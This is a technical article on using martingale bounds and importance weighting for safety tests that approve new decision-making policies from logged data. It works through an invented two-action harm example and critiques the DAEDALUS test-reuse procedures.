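# Martingale bounds for safety tests on data collected by previously approved policies

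## The repeated safety test and why its data are dependent

Martingale bounds are inequalities that limit how far an average of random quantities is likely to differ from its expected value. Most standard confidence bounds do this only for independent quantities. Martingale bounds also work when earlier quantities influence later ones, provided the influence takes a particular form. This makes them useful to anyone who repeatedly updates a decision-making system, such as a search engine or a robot controller, and wants statistical evidence before each update that the new version will not do too much harm.

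The evidence often comes from logs of what earlier versions did, because a live trial would expose people to the version whose safety is in doubt. But earlier tests determined which versions ran, and therefore what the logs contain. Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments*, note that data gathered adaptively can bias standard estimators and make naive confidence intervals miss the true value too often. The software prints an interval as usual, with no warning to the user.

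### The approval loop

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A *safety test* is a rule that approves a new policy only if a confidence bound on its expected cost lies below a set limit. The loop runs like this:

1. The current policy runs. The operator logs each situation, the action, the probability with which the policy chose that action, and the cost that followed.
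2. A developer proposes a new policy, the *candidate*.
3. The safety test uses the logs to estimate what the candidate would have cost, and computes an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected cost.
4. If the bound lies below the limit, the candidate replaces the current policy. Otherwise the current policy stays.
5. Whichever policy is now in place gathers the next data, and the loop starts again.

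Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) published an early version of the repeated safety test in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, and several groups have since built variants. *Off-policy Confidence Sequences* (2021) describes "gated deployment", in which a candidate is held in a staging area while the current policy collects the data used to test it. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) repeat the process with no planned end. In each round, they train a candidate in a simulator, freeze it, test it on real data from the current policy, and then promote or refuse it.

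*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor updates its coding model. Cursor deploys a version, turns users' reactions into a training signal, evaluates the updated version and deploys it if nothing has got markedly worse. Each round takes about five hours. Cursor checks updates with benchmarks rather than a confidence bound on logged data, so its check is not a safety test in the sense used here. A team that wanted such a test at this pace would have to run it several times a day.

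### A running example

In a small invented example, each episode is one complete interaction in which the policy picks action A or action B. A leads to harm with probability 0.02 and B with probability 0.04. The situation is the same in every episode, so a policy is fully described by the probability *b* that it takes B. *Cost* measures the harm done in an episode, here 1 for a harmful episode and 0 for a harmless one, so a policy's expected cost is its harm rate, 0.02 + 0.02*b*.

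| Policy | Chance of taking B | True harm rate | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 20% | 0.024 | Episodes 1–1,000, and 1,001–2,000 if the second policy fails its test |
| Second policy | 50% | 0.030 | Episodes 1,001–2,000, if it passes its test |
| Candidate | 60% | 0.032 | Not during these 2,000 episodes |

The *behavior policy* is the policy that was running when a given observation was collected. For episode 500, it is the first policy. For episode 1,500, it is the second policy if an interim test after episode 1,000 approved it, and otherwise still the first. The interim test can take any form, as long as it uses only the first 1,000 episodes. The candidate's developer specified the candidate before episode 1 and has not changed it since.

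The *cost limit* is the highest expected cost the operator will accept, here 0.05, or five harmful episodes in a hundred. The *error probability* δ is the largest acceptable chance that the test approves a candidate whose expected cost exceeds the limit. It is also 0.05 here, but the two values are unrelated. If a developer repeated the whole procedure, including data collection, a hundred times with the same unsafe candidate, the test should approve that candidate about five times at most.

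The people running the test do not know the harm probabilities, but under those probabilities the candidate is safe, and so is even a policy that always takes B, with a harm rate of 0.04. This test therefore cannot approve an unsafe policy. It can still fail to find enough evidence to approve a safe one, or approve a safe one using a wrong bound. For example, an upper bound of 0.030 for the candidate would be wrong, since the true rate is 0.032, but would still lead to a correct approval. Tangri and Calliess make the same distinction, noting that every false approval requires a failed bound but many failed bounds do not lead to a false approval. The example therefore serves to compare how much data different valid bounds need.

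It also assumes that A and B stay exactly as harmful as they were at the start, which can be a large assumption in practice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies a safety test to language models, assumes that users' prompts have the same distribution in training and deployment, and states that the guarantee can weaken if they change.

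### History and martingale differences

The *history* of an observation is everything observed and decided before it. Mathematicians call this growing record a filtration. For episode 1,001, the history is the first 1,000 actions and costs, plus the verdict on the second policy.

A quantity is *predictable* if the history determines it before the next observation arrives. The behavior policy for episode 1,500 is predictable because it was determined by the test result at episode 1,000, but the cost of episode 1,500 is not predictable. The policy only has to be determined by the time the episode starts, so it is predictable in this sense even though nobody can say before the experiment begins which policy will run.

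A *martingale difference* is a random quantity whose expected value, given the history, is zero. In the example, subtracting the harm rate of the policy then running from an episode's outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if not) gives a martingale difference. For episode 1,500, if the second policy passed its test, the difference is 0.97 with probability 0.03 and −0.03 with probability 0.97. If the second policy failed, the difference is 0.976 with probability 0.024 and −0.024 with probability 0.976. The average is zero in both cases, so the history changes the spread of the difference but not its expected value. The running total of such differences is a martingale, the mathematical model of a fair game.

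This property replaces a good part of what independence normally supplies. Write $D_s$ and $D_t$ for the differences of an earlier and a later episode, and $H_t$ for the history before episode $t$. Since $H_t$ already contains $D_s$,

$$E[D_s D_t] = E\big[D_s \, E[D_t \mid H_t]\big] = E[D_s \cdot 0] = 0.$$

The two differences are uncorrelated, so the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. They are still dependent, because the variance for episode 1,500, given the history, is 0.0291 if the second policy passed and 0.0234 if it failed. The noise in the second half of the data therefore depends on what happened in the first half. A proof that assumes full independence does not apply here, although some bounds proved that way can also be proved without that assumption.

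### Dependence through the behavior policy

Chen and Andrews (2023), in *Optimal Conditional Inference in Adaptive Experiments*, distinguish three choices that experimenters may base on their own results: how to assign actions, when to stop, and which quantity to estimate. Each can invalidate ordinary inference for a different reason. The running example always stops at 2,000 episodes, so only the first and third choices can depend on the results. In an approval loop, the first is the choice of behavior policy and the third is the choice of candidate.

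The behavior policy depends on early outcomes, which therefore affect how much the testers will learn about B. If the second policy passes its interim test, the 2,000 episodes will contain about 700 uses of B, and if it fails, about 400. *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) describes the same structure as a batched bandit, an experiment that revises its action probabilities between batches. Observations within a batch are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) given the earlier batches, but observations across batches are not i.i.d. because earlier results shaped the later design.

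An example shows how this affects a plain average. Suppose the first policy took B 200 times in the first half, and either 4 or 12 of those episodes were harmful, with equal probability. The expected number is 8, and the two outcomes are equally far from it. Suppose also that the interim test approves the second policy after 4 harmful episodes and refuses it after 12.

- After 4 harms, B comes up about 500 more times, with 20 further harms on average. The harm rate for B in the full log is then 24 in 700, or 3.4%.
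- After 12 harms, B comes up about 200 more times, with 8 further harms on average. The harm rate is 20 in 400, or 5%.

The two results average 4.2%, although B's true rate is 4%, because an early rate that was low by chance led to more data, which diluted it, while one that was high by chance was diluted less. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, show that in general the bias equals minus the covariance between the average and the number of observations in it, divided by the expected number of observations. This formula gives the same 0.2 percentage points for the figures above.

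In this case the error is on the cautious side, because the plain average makes B look more harmful than it is. But if a team collected more data on an action whenever its early results looked bad, the covariance and the bias would both change sign, and the plain average would make the action look less harmful than it is.

Martingale bounds account for this kind of dependence. The log records the behavior policy's probability of each action, so the tester can multiply each outcome by the candidate's probability of that action divided by the behavior policy's. Given the history, the expected value of this weighted outcome is the candidate's harm rate, 0.032, whichever policy won the interim test. The weighted outcome minus 0.032 is therefore a martingale difference. The behavior policy may depend on the past in any way, as long as it is predictable and gives some probability to every action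 the candidate might take. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022) rely on this in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* to let a learning algorithm revise the behavior policy after every observation, while the policy they evaluate stays the same.

### Dependence through the candidate

That last condition is easy to break. Suppose the developer had not fixed the candidate in advance, but had scored ten possible policies on the 2,000 episodes, picked the one with the lowest estimated harm and then tested it on those same episodes. That policy's estimate would be lowest partly by luck, and the same luck would count as evidence of safety in the test. Shin and colleagues illustrate the effect with draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Each draw is an unbiased estimate of zero, but the largest of several has a positive expected value, about 1.5 standard deviations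 for ten draws. Picking the lowest harm estimate has the same effect in the other direction, so the chosen policy looks safer than it is and a harmful one could pass the test.

Reusing test data is also a separate problem from the changing behavior policy. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, consider a manufacturer that keeps modifying a medical diagnostic algorithm and checks every modification on the same test set. They assume that the observations in the set are i.i.d., so earlier decisions did not affect how the data were generated. Even so, the developer learns something about the test set from each verdict, later modifications start to fit its random quirks, and the rate of false approvals can rise far above the nominal level. Their procedures limit each report to a single bit, approved or not, and still have to correct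 for the information that bit reveals.

In an approval loop, information from the test data can reach a candidate policy indirectly, even when the training and test sets are separate. Thomas and colleagues point out that a test result influences which policy runs next, that this policy's data help train the next candidate, and that the old test data may then be used to test that candidate too.

A martingale bound cannot help here because the terms it is applied to need not be martingale differences. For episode 300, the weighted outcome minus the candidate's harm rate must have expected value zero given the history before that episode. If the developer picks the candidate after episode 2,000, nobody had chosen that policy at episode 300, and the choice favored policies for which episode 300 happened to look good. The expected value is then generally no longer zero. A sharper inequality would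 not fix this, because the error is in the quantity that goes into the inequality. The solution is to change how developers choose candidates or to allow explicitly for the number of candidates they might have chosen.

Chen and Andrews study batched data where the target of the inference may depend in any way on earlier batches. They prove that if the interval must be correct given the target actually chosen, no method can do better than to use the last batch alone. For a candidate picked after episode 1,000 of the running example, that would mean discarding half the data.

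Published methods do not always separate the two problems. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) presents an approval loop for systems such as search engines. Its algorithm starts from the ranking policy already in production and adds every click to a single log. It adjusts a new policy after each click and deploys that policy once a lower confidence bound on its reward reaches the upper bound for the policy in use. After the first deployment, the log mixes data from several policies, and each new policy was deployed because of earlier entries. The same entries also both train and test the new policy. The safety proof nevertheless takes its confidence bound from earlier work on independent observations. In experiments on text classification and document retrieval, the algorithm never did worse than the baseline, which is reassuring for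 those tasks but does not fix the proof. A martingale bound would handle the mixture of behavior policies, but the algorithm would also have to stop testing the new policy on the clicks that trained it.

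## Reweighting outcomes when earlier results chose the policy

An episode's *importance weight* is the candidate policy's probability of taking the observed actions, divided by the behavior policy's. If the candidate is three times as likely to take an action as the behavior policy was, each logged use of that action gets a weight of 3. The average of the weighted outcomes estimates the candidate's expected outcome.

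Many proofs that this estimate is unbiased assume a fixed behavior policy. The proof is only slightly longer when the choice of policy depends on earlier results.

### The proof for a single decision

For episode $t$, write $S_t$ for the situation, $A_t$ for the action and $C_t$ for the cost. Let $\beta_t(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the behavior policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, $\pi(a \mid s)$ the same probability for the candidate, and $c(s,a)$ the expected cost of that action in that situation. The weight is $W_t = \pi(A_t \mid S_t)/\beta_t(A_t \mid S_t)$. Then

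$$\begin{aligned}
E[W_t C_t \mid H_t] &= \sum_s P(s \mid H_t) \sum_a \beta_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\beta_t(a \mid s)}\,c(s,a) \\
&= \sum_s P(s \mid H_t) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,c(s,a) \\
&= \text{the candidate's expected cost.}
\end{aligned}$$

The top line sums, over every possible situation and action, the probability of the pair times its weight and its expected cost. The probability of the action is $\beta_t$ because the behavior policy is predictable, meaning that the history fully determines $\beta_t$, however much earlier results influenced it. In the middle line $\beta_t$ cancels, provided it is above zero wherever $\pi$ is. The last line holds if the candidate would have met the same situations and costs.

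Waudby-Smith and colleagues open the proof of their main theorem with this calculation. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, applies it to an evaluator who repeatedly chooses which group of test cases to sample next. Hait states that the evaluator must compute each group's sampling probability from past data, then draw a group using those probabilities, and only then see the outcome. An operator who deletes some episodes after seeing their costs breaks this order, because $\beta_t$ is then no longer the probability that an action ends up in the log.

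In the running example, the candidate takes A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6, which gives these weights:

| Behavior policy | Action | Probability | Weight | Harm rate | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| First policy | B | 0.2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.024 |
| Second policy | A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| Second policy | B | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.04 | 0.024 |

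The products add up to 0.032 under either policy, which is the candidate's true harm rate.

Weighting also removes the bias from the earlier illustration, in which B caused either 4 or 12 harms in the first half and the interim test approved the second policy only after 4. Suppose every other count equals its expected value. After 4 early harms, the weighted total is 12 from those harms, 24 from B in the second half and 16 from A, which is 52, or 0.026 per episode. After 12 early harms, it is 36 + 24 + 16 = 76, or 0.038 per episode. The average of the two is exactly 0.032. The bias disappears because the weighted average always divides by 2,000, not by the number of times B was chosen.

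The two branches are still wrong individually, in opposite directions. A 5% error probability therefore applies to all runs of the procedure taken together. The bound may fail more than 5% of the time among the runs in which the second policy passed its test.

### Martingale differences with unequal noise

The weighted outcomes minus 0.032 are therefore martingale differences, but they are not identically distributed. Under the first policy, a weighted outcome can be 0, 0.5 or 3, with a variance of about 0.075. Under the second, it can be 0, 0.8 or 1.2, with a variance of about 0.034. The outcomes are also not independent, because the interim test result determines which distribution applies in the second half.

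*Adaptive Inference for Functionals of M-Estimands* (2026) establishes the same property for the much wider class of quantities that minimize an expected loss. It also considers dividing each term by an estimate of its standard deviation given the history, to even out the noise. This estimate must be predictable, because if it used the current outcome, the terms would generally no longer have expected value zero.

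### Episodes with several decisions

Many systems make a series of decisions before the cost of an episode is known. Let $s_k$ be everything that has happened in the episode up to decision $k$, and let $\tau$ stand for the whole trajectory of situations and actions. The probability of a trajectory alternates between factors that belong to the environment and factors that belong to the policy. In the ratio of the two probabilities, the environment's factors cancel:

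$$W(\tau) = \frac{P(s_1)\,\pi(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\,\pi(a_2 \mid s_2)\cdots}{P(s_1)\,\beta_t(a_1 \mid s_1)\,P(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1)\,\beta_t(a_2 \mid s_2)\cdots} = \prod_{k} \frac{\pi(a_k \mid s_k)}{\beta_t(a_k \mid s_k)}.$$

The tester therefore needs no model of how the environment responds within an episode. With the trajectory in place of the single situation and action, the earlier proof carries over:

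$$E[W_t C_t \mid H_t] = \sum_\tau P_{\beta_t}(\tau)\,W(\tau)\,c(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau)\,c(\tau).$$

When the cost depends on the whole episode, all the factors are necessary. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point about language models, where each token (a word or piece of a word) is a decision. The ratio for one token corrects the probability of choosing that token given the preceding text, but not the probability of the preceding text itself. If each episode of the running example had two decisions and the tester used only the weight of the second, the first decision would still be B 20% of the time in the reweighted data, instead of 60%.

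The product can become very large. Ten decisions in a row for B under the first policy have a weight of 3 to the tenth power, or 59,049. Testers can limit this by clipping large weights or by weighting each decision's cost separately. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) instead replaces the product with the ratio of how often the two policies visit a given situation and take a given action there. That ratio usually has to be estimated, and an error in the estimate can bias the result, so the exact argument above no longer applies.

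### Probabilities must be logged as actually used

The $\beta_t$ that cancels in the proof is the true probability of the action, so the cancellation fails if the log contains a different number. London and Joachims (2022), in *Control Variate Diagnostics for Detecting Problems in Logged Bandit Feedback*, describe a common cause of this mismatch in recommender systems. A policy selects an item, and a separate filter then rejects it, for example because it is unsuitable for children. The log keeps the policy's probabilities, but what users see depends on both the policy and the filter.

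Suppose a filter in the running example blocks half of the first policy's B choices and serves A instead. The true probabilities are then 90% for A and 10% for B, but the log still records 80% and 20%. The expected weighted outcome is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 3 × 0.04 = 0.021, so the candidate looks about a third less harmful than it is. The estimate is too low even if the filter will also apply to the candidate after deployment, since the filtered candidate's harm rate would be 0.026. The safest course is to treat the policy and everything downstream of it as one policy, and to log the combined policy's probabilities.

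With language models, even unfiltered probabilities can be wrong. Developers often generate text with one program and compute training updates with another. The two programs load the same model but differ in numerical details, so they assign different probabilities to the same token. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the difference was small on average but reached 1.0 for some extreme tokens, meaning one program assigned a probability of 1 and the other 0. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a simpler cause. Many systems sample only from the most probable tokens but report probabilities computed before the rest were excluded. Its remedy is to report probabilities from the distribution that produced the token.

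These papers are about training, but a safety test on the same logs would need the same ratios, and small errors in them compound. If the ratio is 1% too high at each of 500 tokens, the weight of the whole response is about 145 times what it should be.

### Every action the candidate may take needs a chance of appearing

If the behavior policy never takes an action, the log contains no outcomes for that action to reweight. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) show in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the estimate then omits each missing action's expected outcome multiplied by the candidate's probability of taking it. If the first policy always took A, the average weighted outcome would tend to 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008, and the 0.024 due to B would be missing. More data from the same policy would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

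Such an omission makes the candidate look worse when the outcomes are rewards, which is at least cautious, but safer when they are costs. Douglas and colleagues show that leaving actions out can still reduce the overall squared error in small samples, because it avoids very large weights. That may be worthwhile for a recommender system that only needs an accurate estimate, but a safety test should not accept an error that always favors approval.

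The condition covers only actions the candidate might take, but it applies to every episode that enters the average. This rules out data from some popular learning algorithms. An upper-confidence-bound algorithm takes the action with the highest optimistic estimate, so given the history it takes one action with probability 1 and all others with probability 0, even though it may try every action over a long run. Thompson sampling draws a plausible model of the environment at random and takes the best action under that model, so it always gives each action some chance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues accept data from Thompson sampling for this reason, although they note that its probabilities can be hard to compute.

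The candidate's probabilities must also stay fixed while its test data are collected. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) observes that some standard methods let the behavior policy depend on the history, but none of those it reviews let the evaluated policy do so.

### The environment must not react to earlier actions

The last line of the proof assumed that the candidate would have met the same situations and costs as the logged policies. Under the precise condition given by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the distribution of situations may depend on earlier situations, but not on earlier actions or rewards. The same holds for the distribution of the reward given the current situation and action. Both distributions may therefore drift over time, as long as the system's own behavior does not cause the drift.

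Suppose B's harm probability rises from 0.04 to 0.06 in the second half for seasonal reasons. The candidate's harm probability then rises from 0.032 to 0.044, and the weighted outcomes estimate its average over the logged period, 0.038. A bound on this average has to allow for the change. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, a bound that assumes a constant value missed the true average after the value jumped at observation 1,000, and they derive a separate bound that allows the value to change. Even a correct bound on 0.038 applies only to the logged period, and a candidate deployed now would have a harm probability of 0.044.

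The condition fails if, for example, attackers learn to exploit whichever action the system uses most. Suppose B causes harm with probability 0.04 when the system uses it in 20% of episodes, but 0.10 when the system uses it in 60%. Data from the first policy would still give an estimated harm rate of 0.032 for the candidate. After deployment, its harm rate would be 0.4 × 0.02 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.068, above the limit of 0.05.

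The bound of Waudby-Smith and colleagues remains valid in such a case, but for a different quantity. For each logged episode, that quantity is the outcome if the candidate had taken over for that episode alone, after a history that other policies had produced. The bound no longer describes what would have happened if the candidate had run from the start, which is a serious gap for a team deciding on a permanent replacement.

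People can also affect one another within the same period. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a vaccine trial, where one person's vaccination changes another's risk. Douglas and colleagues mention social platforms, where a recommendation to one user can influence others. Treating a whole episode as one observation accounts for reactions within it, through the product of weights, but not for effects that carry over from one episode to the next. A team can look for such effects by comparing each approved policy's cost in operation with the cost predicted from the weighted log.

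### Checking that the weights average about 1

Replacing every cost in the proof with 1 gives $E[W_t \mid H_t] = 1$, so the average weight should be close to 1 in every batch, whichever policy was running. London and Joachims use this to test data quality, which requires only the logged probabilities and a policy to compare them with.

In the running example, the average weight over 1,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.03 under the first policy and 0.006 under the second. If the log is correct, the average should fall roughly between 0.94 and 1.06 in the first half and, if the second policy ran, between 0.99 and 1.01 in the second half. The hidden filter would lower the first-half average to about 0.75, far outside that range. It is better to check each batch separately, because when batches are combined, a low average in one can cancel a high average in another.

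Policies other than the candidate can also go in the numerator. London and Joachims also use a policy that picks every action with equal probability, and a set of policies that each always pick one action. With the hidden filter, the average weight is 0.5 for "always B" and 1.125 for "always A", which shows that B is the filtered action. In their simulations with ten actions and 100,000 records, both versions reliably detected that a rare action was unavailable in a tenth of the records. The version with one policy per action is more sensitive to filtering but raises more false alarms, since it runs a separate test for each action.

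Wrong probabilities can pass the check. London and Joachims give an example with three actions, logged at 10%, 10% and 80% but actually taken 5%, 15% and 80% of the time. For a policy that picks all three equally often, the errors cancel and the average weight is exactly 1. Checking with a policy that always picks the first action would reveal the error, because the average weight would be 0.5. The check is also nearly useless when the comparison policy nearly matches the logged probabilities, because every weight is then near 1 whether or not they are correct.

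A harder problem arises when nobody recorded the probabilities and an analyst estimates them from how often each action appears. Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, prove that the average weight then equals 1 for any comparison policy, even if a hidden factor influenced both the actions and the outcomes. They simulate a recommender with one item that everyone likes fairly well and another that only a minority likes, but strongly. The old policy mostly showed the niche item to that minority, and the log does not record who belonged to it. Even with two million records, the weighted estimate was higher for the worse policy, which showed the niche item to everyone. An approval loop can avoid this by recording the true probability when each decision is made.

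The check also doesn't use the outcomes, so the average weight stays at 1 even if harms are recorded wrongly, harm rates drift with the seasons or attackers adapt to the system.

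## Keeping the candidate policy independent of the data that test it

Importance weights correct for a changing behavior policy, but only if the developer fixed the candidate before the test episodes ran. This is inconvenient in an approval loop, where the developer wants to train each candidate on the newest data and also test it on as much data as possible. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2015), describes preliminary experiments in which candidates were chosen and tested on the same log. This method approved bad policies far too often.

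The usual solution is to divide the log. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set. Their algorithm uses the training set to choose one candidate, preferring policies it predicts will pass, and then tests that candidate once on the test set. Nothing in the test set influenced the search, so the probability of approving an unsafe candidate is at most δ, however the search worked. They bound rewards from below instead of costs from above, but the same reasoning applies.

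### Repeating the test with DAEDALUS

DAEDALUS is their algorithm for repeating this procedure:

1. From a list of approved policies, which at first contains only the initial policy, the algorithm runs the one with the best estimated performance for a set number of episodes.
2. It adds a fifth of the new episodes to the training set and the rest to the test set.
3. It uses the whole training set to find a candidate, and tests that candidate on the whole test set.
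4. If the candidate passes and its estimated performance beats that of every policy on the list, the algorithm adds it to the list and empties the test set.

In each round, the probability of approving an unsafe policy is at most δ, so the probability of approving at least one over *k* rounds is at most min{1, *k*δ}. The dissertation gives this bound, but the same passage in the conference paper has min{1, 2δ}. That must be a misprint, since three independent tests of unsafe candidates, each with a 5% chance of approval, would approve at least one 14% of the time, which is more than the 10% that 2δ allows. With δ = 0.05, the correct bound reaches 1 after 20 rounds. The guarantee for each round still holds then, but there is none for the series as a whole.

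DAEDALUS keeps its test data after a refusal and uses them again to test the next candidate. The same policy goes on running after a refusal, so the new training data are the same as if no test had taken place. A developer who reacts to the refusal knows only that the candidate failed, and would react the same way to any other test set that led to a refusal. The old test data therefore cannot influence which candidate comes next after a refusal, and that candidate's test is valid. This no longer holds if the developer also sees the estimate or the individual outcomes.

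### How old test data influence a new candidate

DAEDALUS2 is the same algorithm without the emptying step. In the running example, a problem arises if the developer trains the candidate after episode 2,000 instead of specifying it in advance. Suppose the operator splits each thousand episodes into 200 for training and 800 for testing.

1. The interim test uses the 800 test episodes from the first half. By luck, B caused few harms in them, so the second policy passes.
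2. The second policy runs in the second half, and takes B in half of the episodes instead of a fifth.
3. The 200 new training episodes contain about 100 uses of B, instead of about 40.
4. With more evidence on B, the developer trains a candidate that relies on B more than it otherwise would have.
5. The final test uses 1,600 test episodes, including the 800 in which B looked safe by luck.

Splitting each batch ensures that no episode is used both to train and to test the candidate. But the result of the first test determines which policy collects the whole second batch, including the part later used for training, so the candidate can still depend on the first test episodes. DAEDALUS avoids this problem because it would have discarded those 800 episodes when it approved the second policy.

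DAEDALUS2 also uses the test data to estimate which approved policy performs best, giving the old outcomes a second way to influence which policy runs next.

### Why no inequality can repair the test

In the simplest case, the old test set is a single episode collected by a policy that always took B, so the importance weight for the policy "always B" is 1. B is harmful with probability 0.5. The loop proposes "always B" as the next candidate only if the episode was harmless, so whenever "always B" is tested, the old episode has a cost of 0, although the true expected cost is 0.5.

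Whenever "always B" is the candidate, the outcome minus 0.5 equals −0.5. Its mean is then not zero, so it is not a martingale difference and no martingale inequality applies. An upper bound that is correct whenever "always B" is the candidate would have to be at least 0.5 after a harmless episode. Since B's harm probability could also have been 0.9 or 0.99, the bound would have to be 1, which holds for any policy.

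A single episode is unlikely to mislead anyone, since the exact 95% upper bound on the probability of harm after one harmless episode is still 0.95. The problem becomes serious when there are many candidates. Suppose there are 1,000 variants of B, each with ten test episodes and a 0.5 probability of causing harm in any episode. The chance that a given variant caused no harm in its ten episodes is 1 in 1,024, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 caused none is about 62%. For a variant chosen in advance, the exact 95% upper bound after ten harmless episodes is 0.26. If the loop proposes a variant because of its clean record and retests it on the same ten episodes, it will get a false bound in about 62% of runs, rather than the 5% at most that a 95% bound allows.

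### How much one test result can reveal

Thomas argues that the dependence in DAEDALUS2 is small because it passes through a single yes-or-no result. We can bound its effect by comparing two versions of the second round, one in which the second policy always runs and one in which the first policy always does. Each version leads to its own next candidate, which is independent of the old test data, so each version's test wrongly approves with probability at most δ. The real loop follows one of the two versions, depending on the interim result, so it wrongly approves with probability at most 2δ.

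One result can therefore at most double the error probability, and each further result can double it again. Feng and colleagues describe the candidates a developer might propose as a branching tree, which contains 2<sup>*T*</sup> − 1 possible tests for *T* rounds, or 1,023 for ten rounds.

This is a worst case, and Thomas and colleagues expected the real effect to be much smaller. Their proof covers only DAEDALUS, but they recommended DAEDALUS2 because its test set grows in every round instead of starting again after each approval. They expected the safety margin in their strictest confidence bound to far outweigh the bias. In a simulation with a skewed distribution, that 95% bound never failed in 100,000 trials. Their expectation was reasonable for that bound, but the t-test and bootstrap versions they also used have no such dependable margin. Relying on this margin also makes the safety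 of the loop depend on an inefficient bound, so a team that later switched to a tighter one would lose the margin without noticing.

### The experiments with DAEDALUS2

Thomas and colleagues tried DAEDALUS2 on three problems. The first was a gridworld in which an agent crosses a four-by-four board. The second was Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car must build up momentum to climb a hill. The third was choosing advertisements for website visitors, using data from a large company. In each case, a policy counted as unsafe if it performed worse than the initial policy, and δ was 5%.

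| Problem | Trials | Episodes between tests | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld | 100 | 100 | None |
| Mountain Car | 100 | 50 | Below 0.6% |
| Advertising | 10 | 50 to 500 | None |

These rates are well below 5%, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. Ten trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to 26% per trial, by the same calculation as for ten harmless episodes. For the gridworld's 100 trials, the upper limit is 3%. In Mountain Car, one bad trial in 100 would be a rate of 1%, so the 0.6% presumably counts individual tests. Each trial had up to 18 tests, so 0.6% could mean as many as ten wrong approvals, each in a different trial.

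A larger problem is that most of the approved policies really were better. In Mountain Car, performance rose from about 0.2 to nearly 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test can only make a wrong approval when the candidate is unsafe, so reusing test data had few chances to cause one. The experiments also did not include DAEDALUS, so they do not show how much emptying the test set would have lowered performance. With 200 episodes of Mountain Car, some versions of DAEDALUS2 reached a performance of 0.7 to 0.86, compared with about 0.6 for a single test on data from the initial policy. The paper attributes this to collecting data with better and better policies, which DAEDALUS also does.

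A more demanding experiment would make every candidate slightly unsafe. Feng and colleagues did this for a prediction model. Their initial model was already the correct one, so every change made it worse. A simulated developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases, and kept going in any direction that had passed. Each test had a 10% error probability, but at least one bad change passed in 75% of runs. By the end, the model's AUC, a score of how well it ranks cases, appeared to have risen by at least 0.02 in the test results, but on average it had fallen by 0.025. Running 50 tests would cause some of these errors even without reusing data, so the 75% does not isolate the effect of reuse. The experiment still shows how badly repeated testing on the same data can fail when the candidates are poor, which the DAEDALUS2 experiments could not show.

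### Testing only on later data

The simplest remedy is to split the data by time. The developer may train on all data collected before the candidate is final, and the test uses only data collected afterwards. The candidate is then part of the history of every test episode, so the weighted outcomes minus the candidate's expected cost are martingale differences again.

Keeping the candidate independent of the test data delays the test and shrinks the test set. For a candidate fixed after episode 1,000 of the running example, losing half the data makes the standard error 41% larger if the first policy is still running. If the second policy has replaced it, the increase is 12%, because the weighted outcomes are then less noisy. The oldest data are often the least useful, since they tend to come from the policies that least resemble the candidate.

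DAEDALUS empties the test set only when a candidate is approved, so the old test data remain usable after a refusal. When many candidates fail, this requires less data than a split by time, where a developer who revises a refused candidate has to start collecting test data again. But DAEDALUS also requires that developers learn nothing from the test set except the result, which is hard to enforce when the same people run the system and investigate its failures. With a split by time, they can study the old data as closely as they like.

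Both remedies are burdensome if the bound needs a lot of data. In Mountain Car, the strictest bound of Thomas and colleagues supported a single improvement with 900 episodes, or with 400 when the search stayed closer to the initial policy. Collecting that many episodes again after every approval would slow the loop considerably.

### Bounds that hold for every candidate in a class

A developer can use all the data both to choose a candidate and to test it if the bound holds for every possible candidate at once. Suppose the developer lists *K* candidates before data collection starts and computes each one's bound with error probability δ/*K*. The chance that any of the *K* bounds fails is then at most δ, so the developer may choose among the candidates in any way, even by looking at the test data.

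The width of many bounds is proportional to the square root of ln(1/δ), which becomes ln(*K*/δ) for *K* candidates. For δ = 0.05, the cost is:

| Candidates | ln(*K*/δ) | Width, relative to one candidate | Data needed for the same width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.33 | 1.8 times |
| 20 | 6.0 | 1.41 | 2 times |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.82 | 3.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 16.8 | 2.37 | 5.6 times |

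If all the data are equally noisy and there are fewer than 20 candidates, this correction loosens the bound less than discarding half of the data would. It also fixes the error in the example with 1,000 variants of B, where the corrected upper bound after ten harmless episodes is 63%, above the true 50%.

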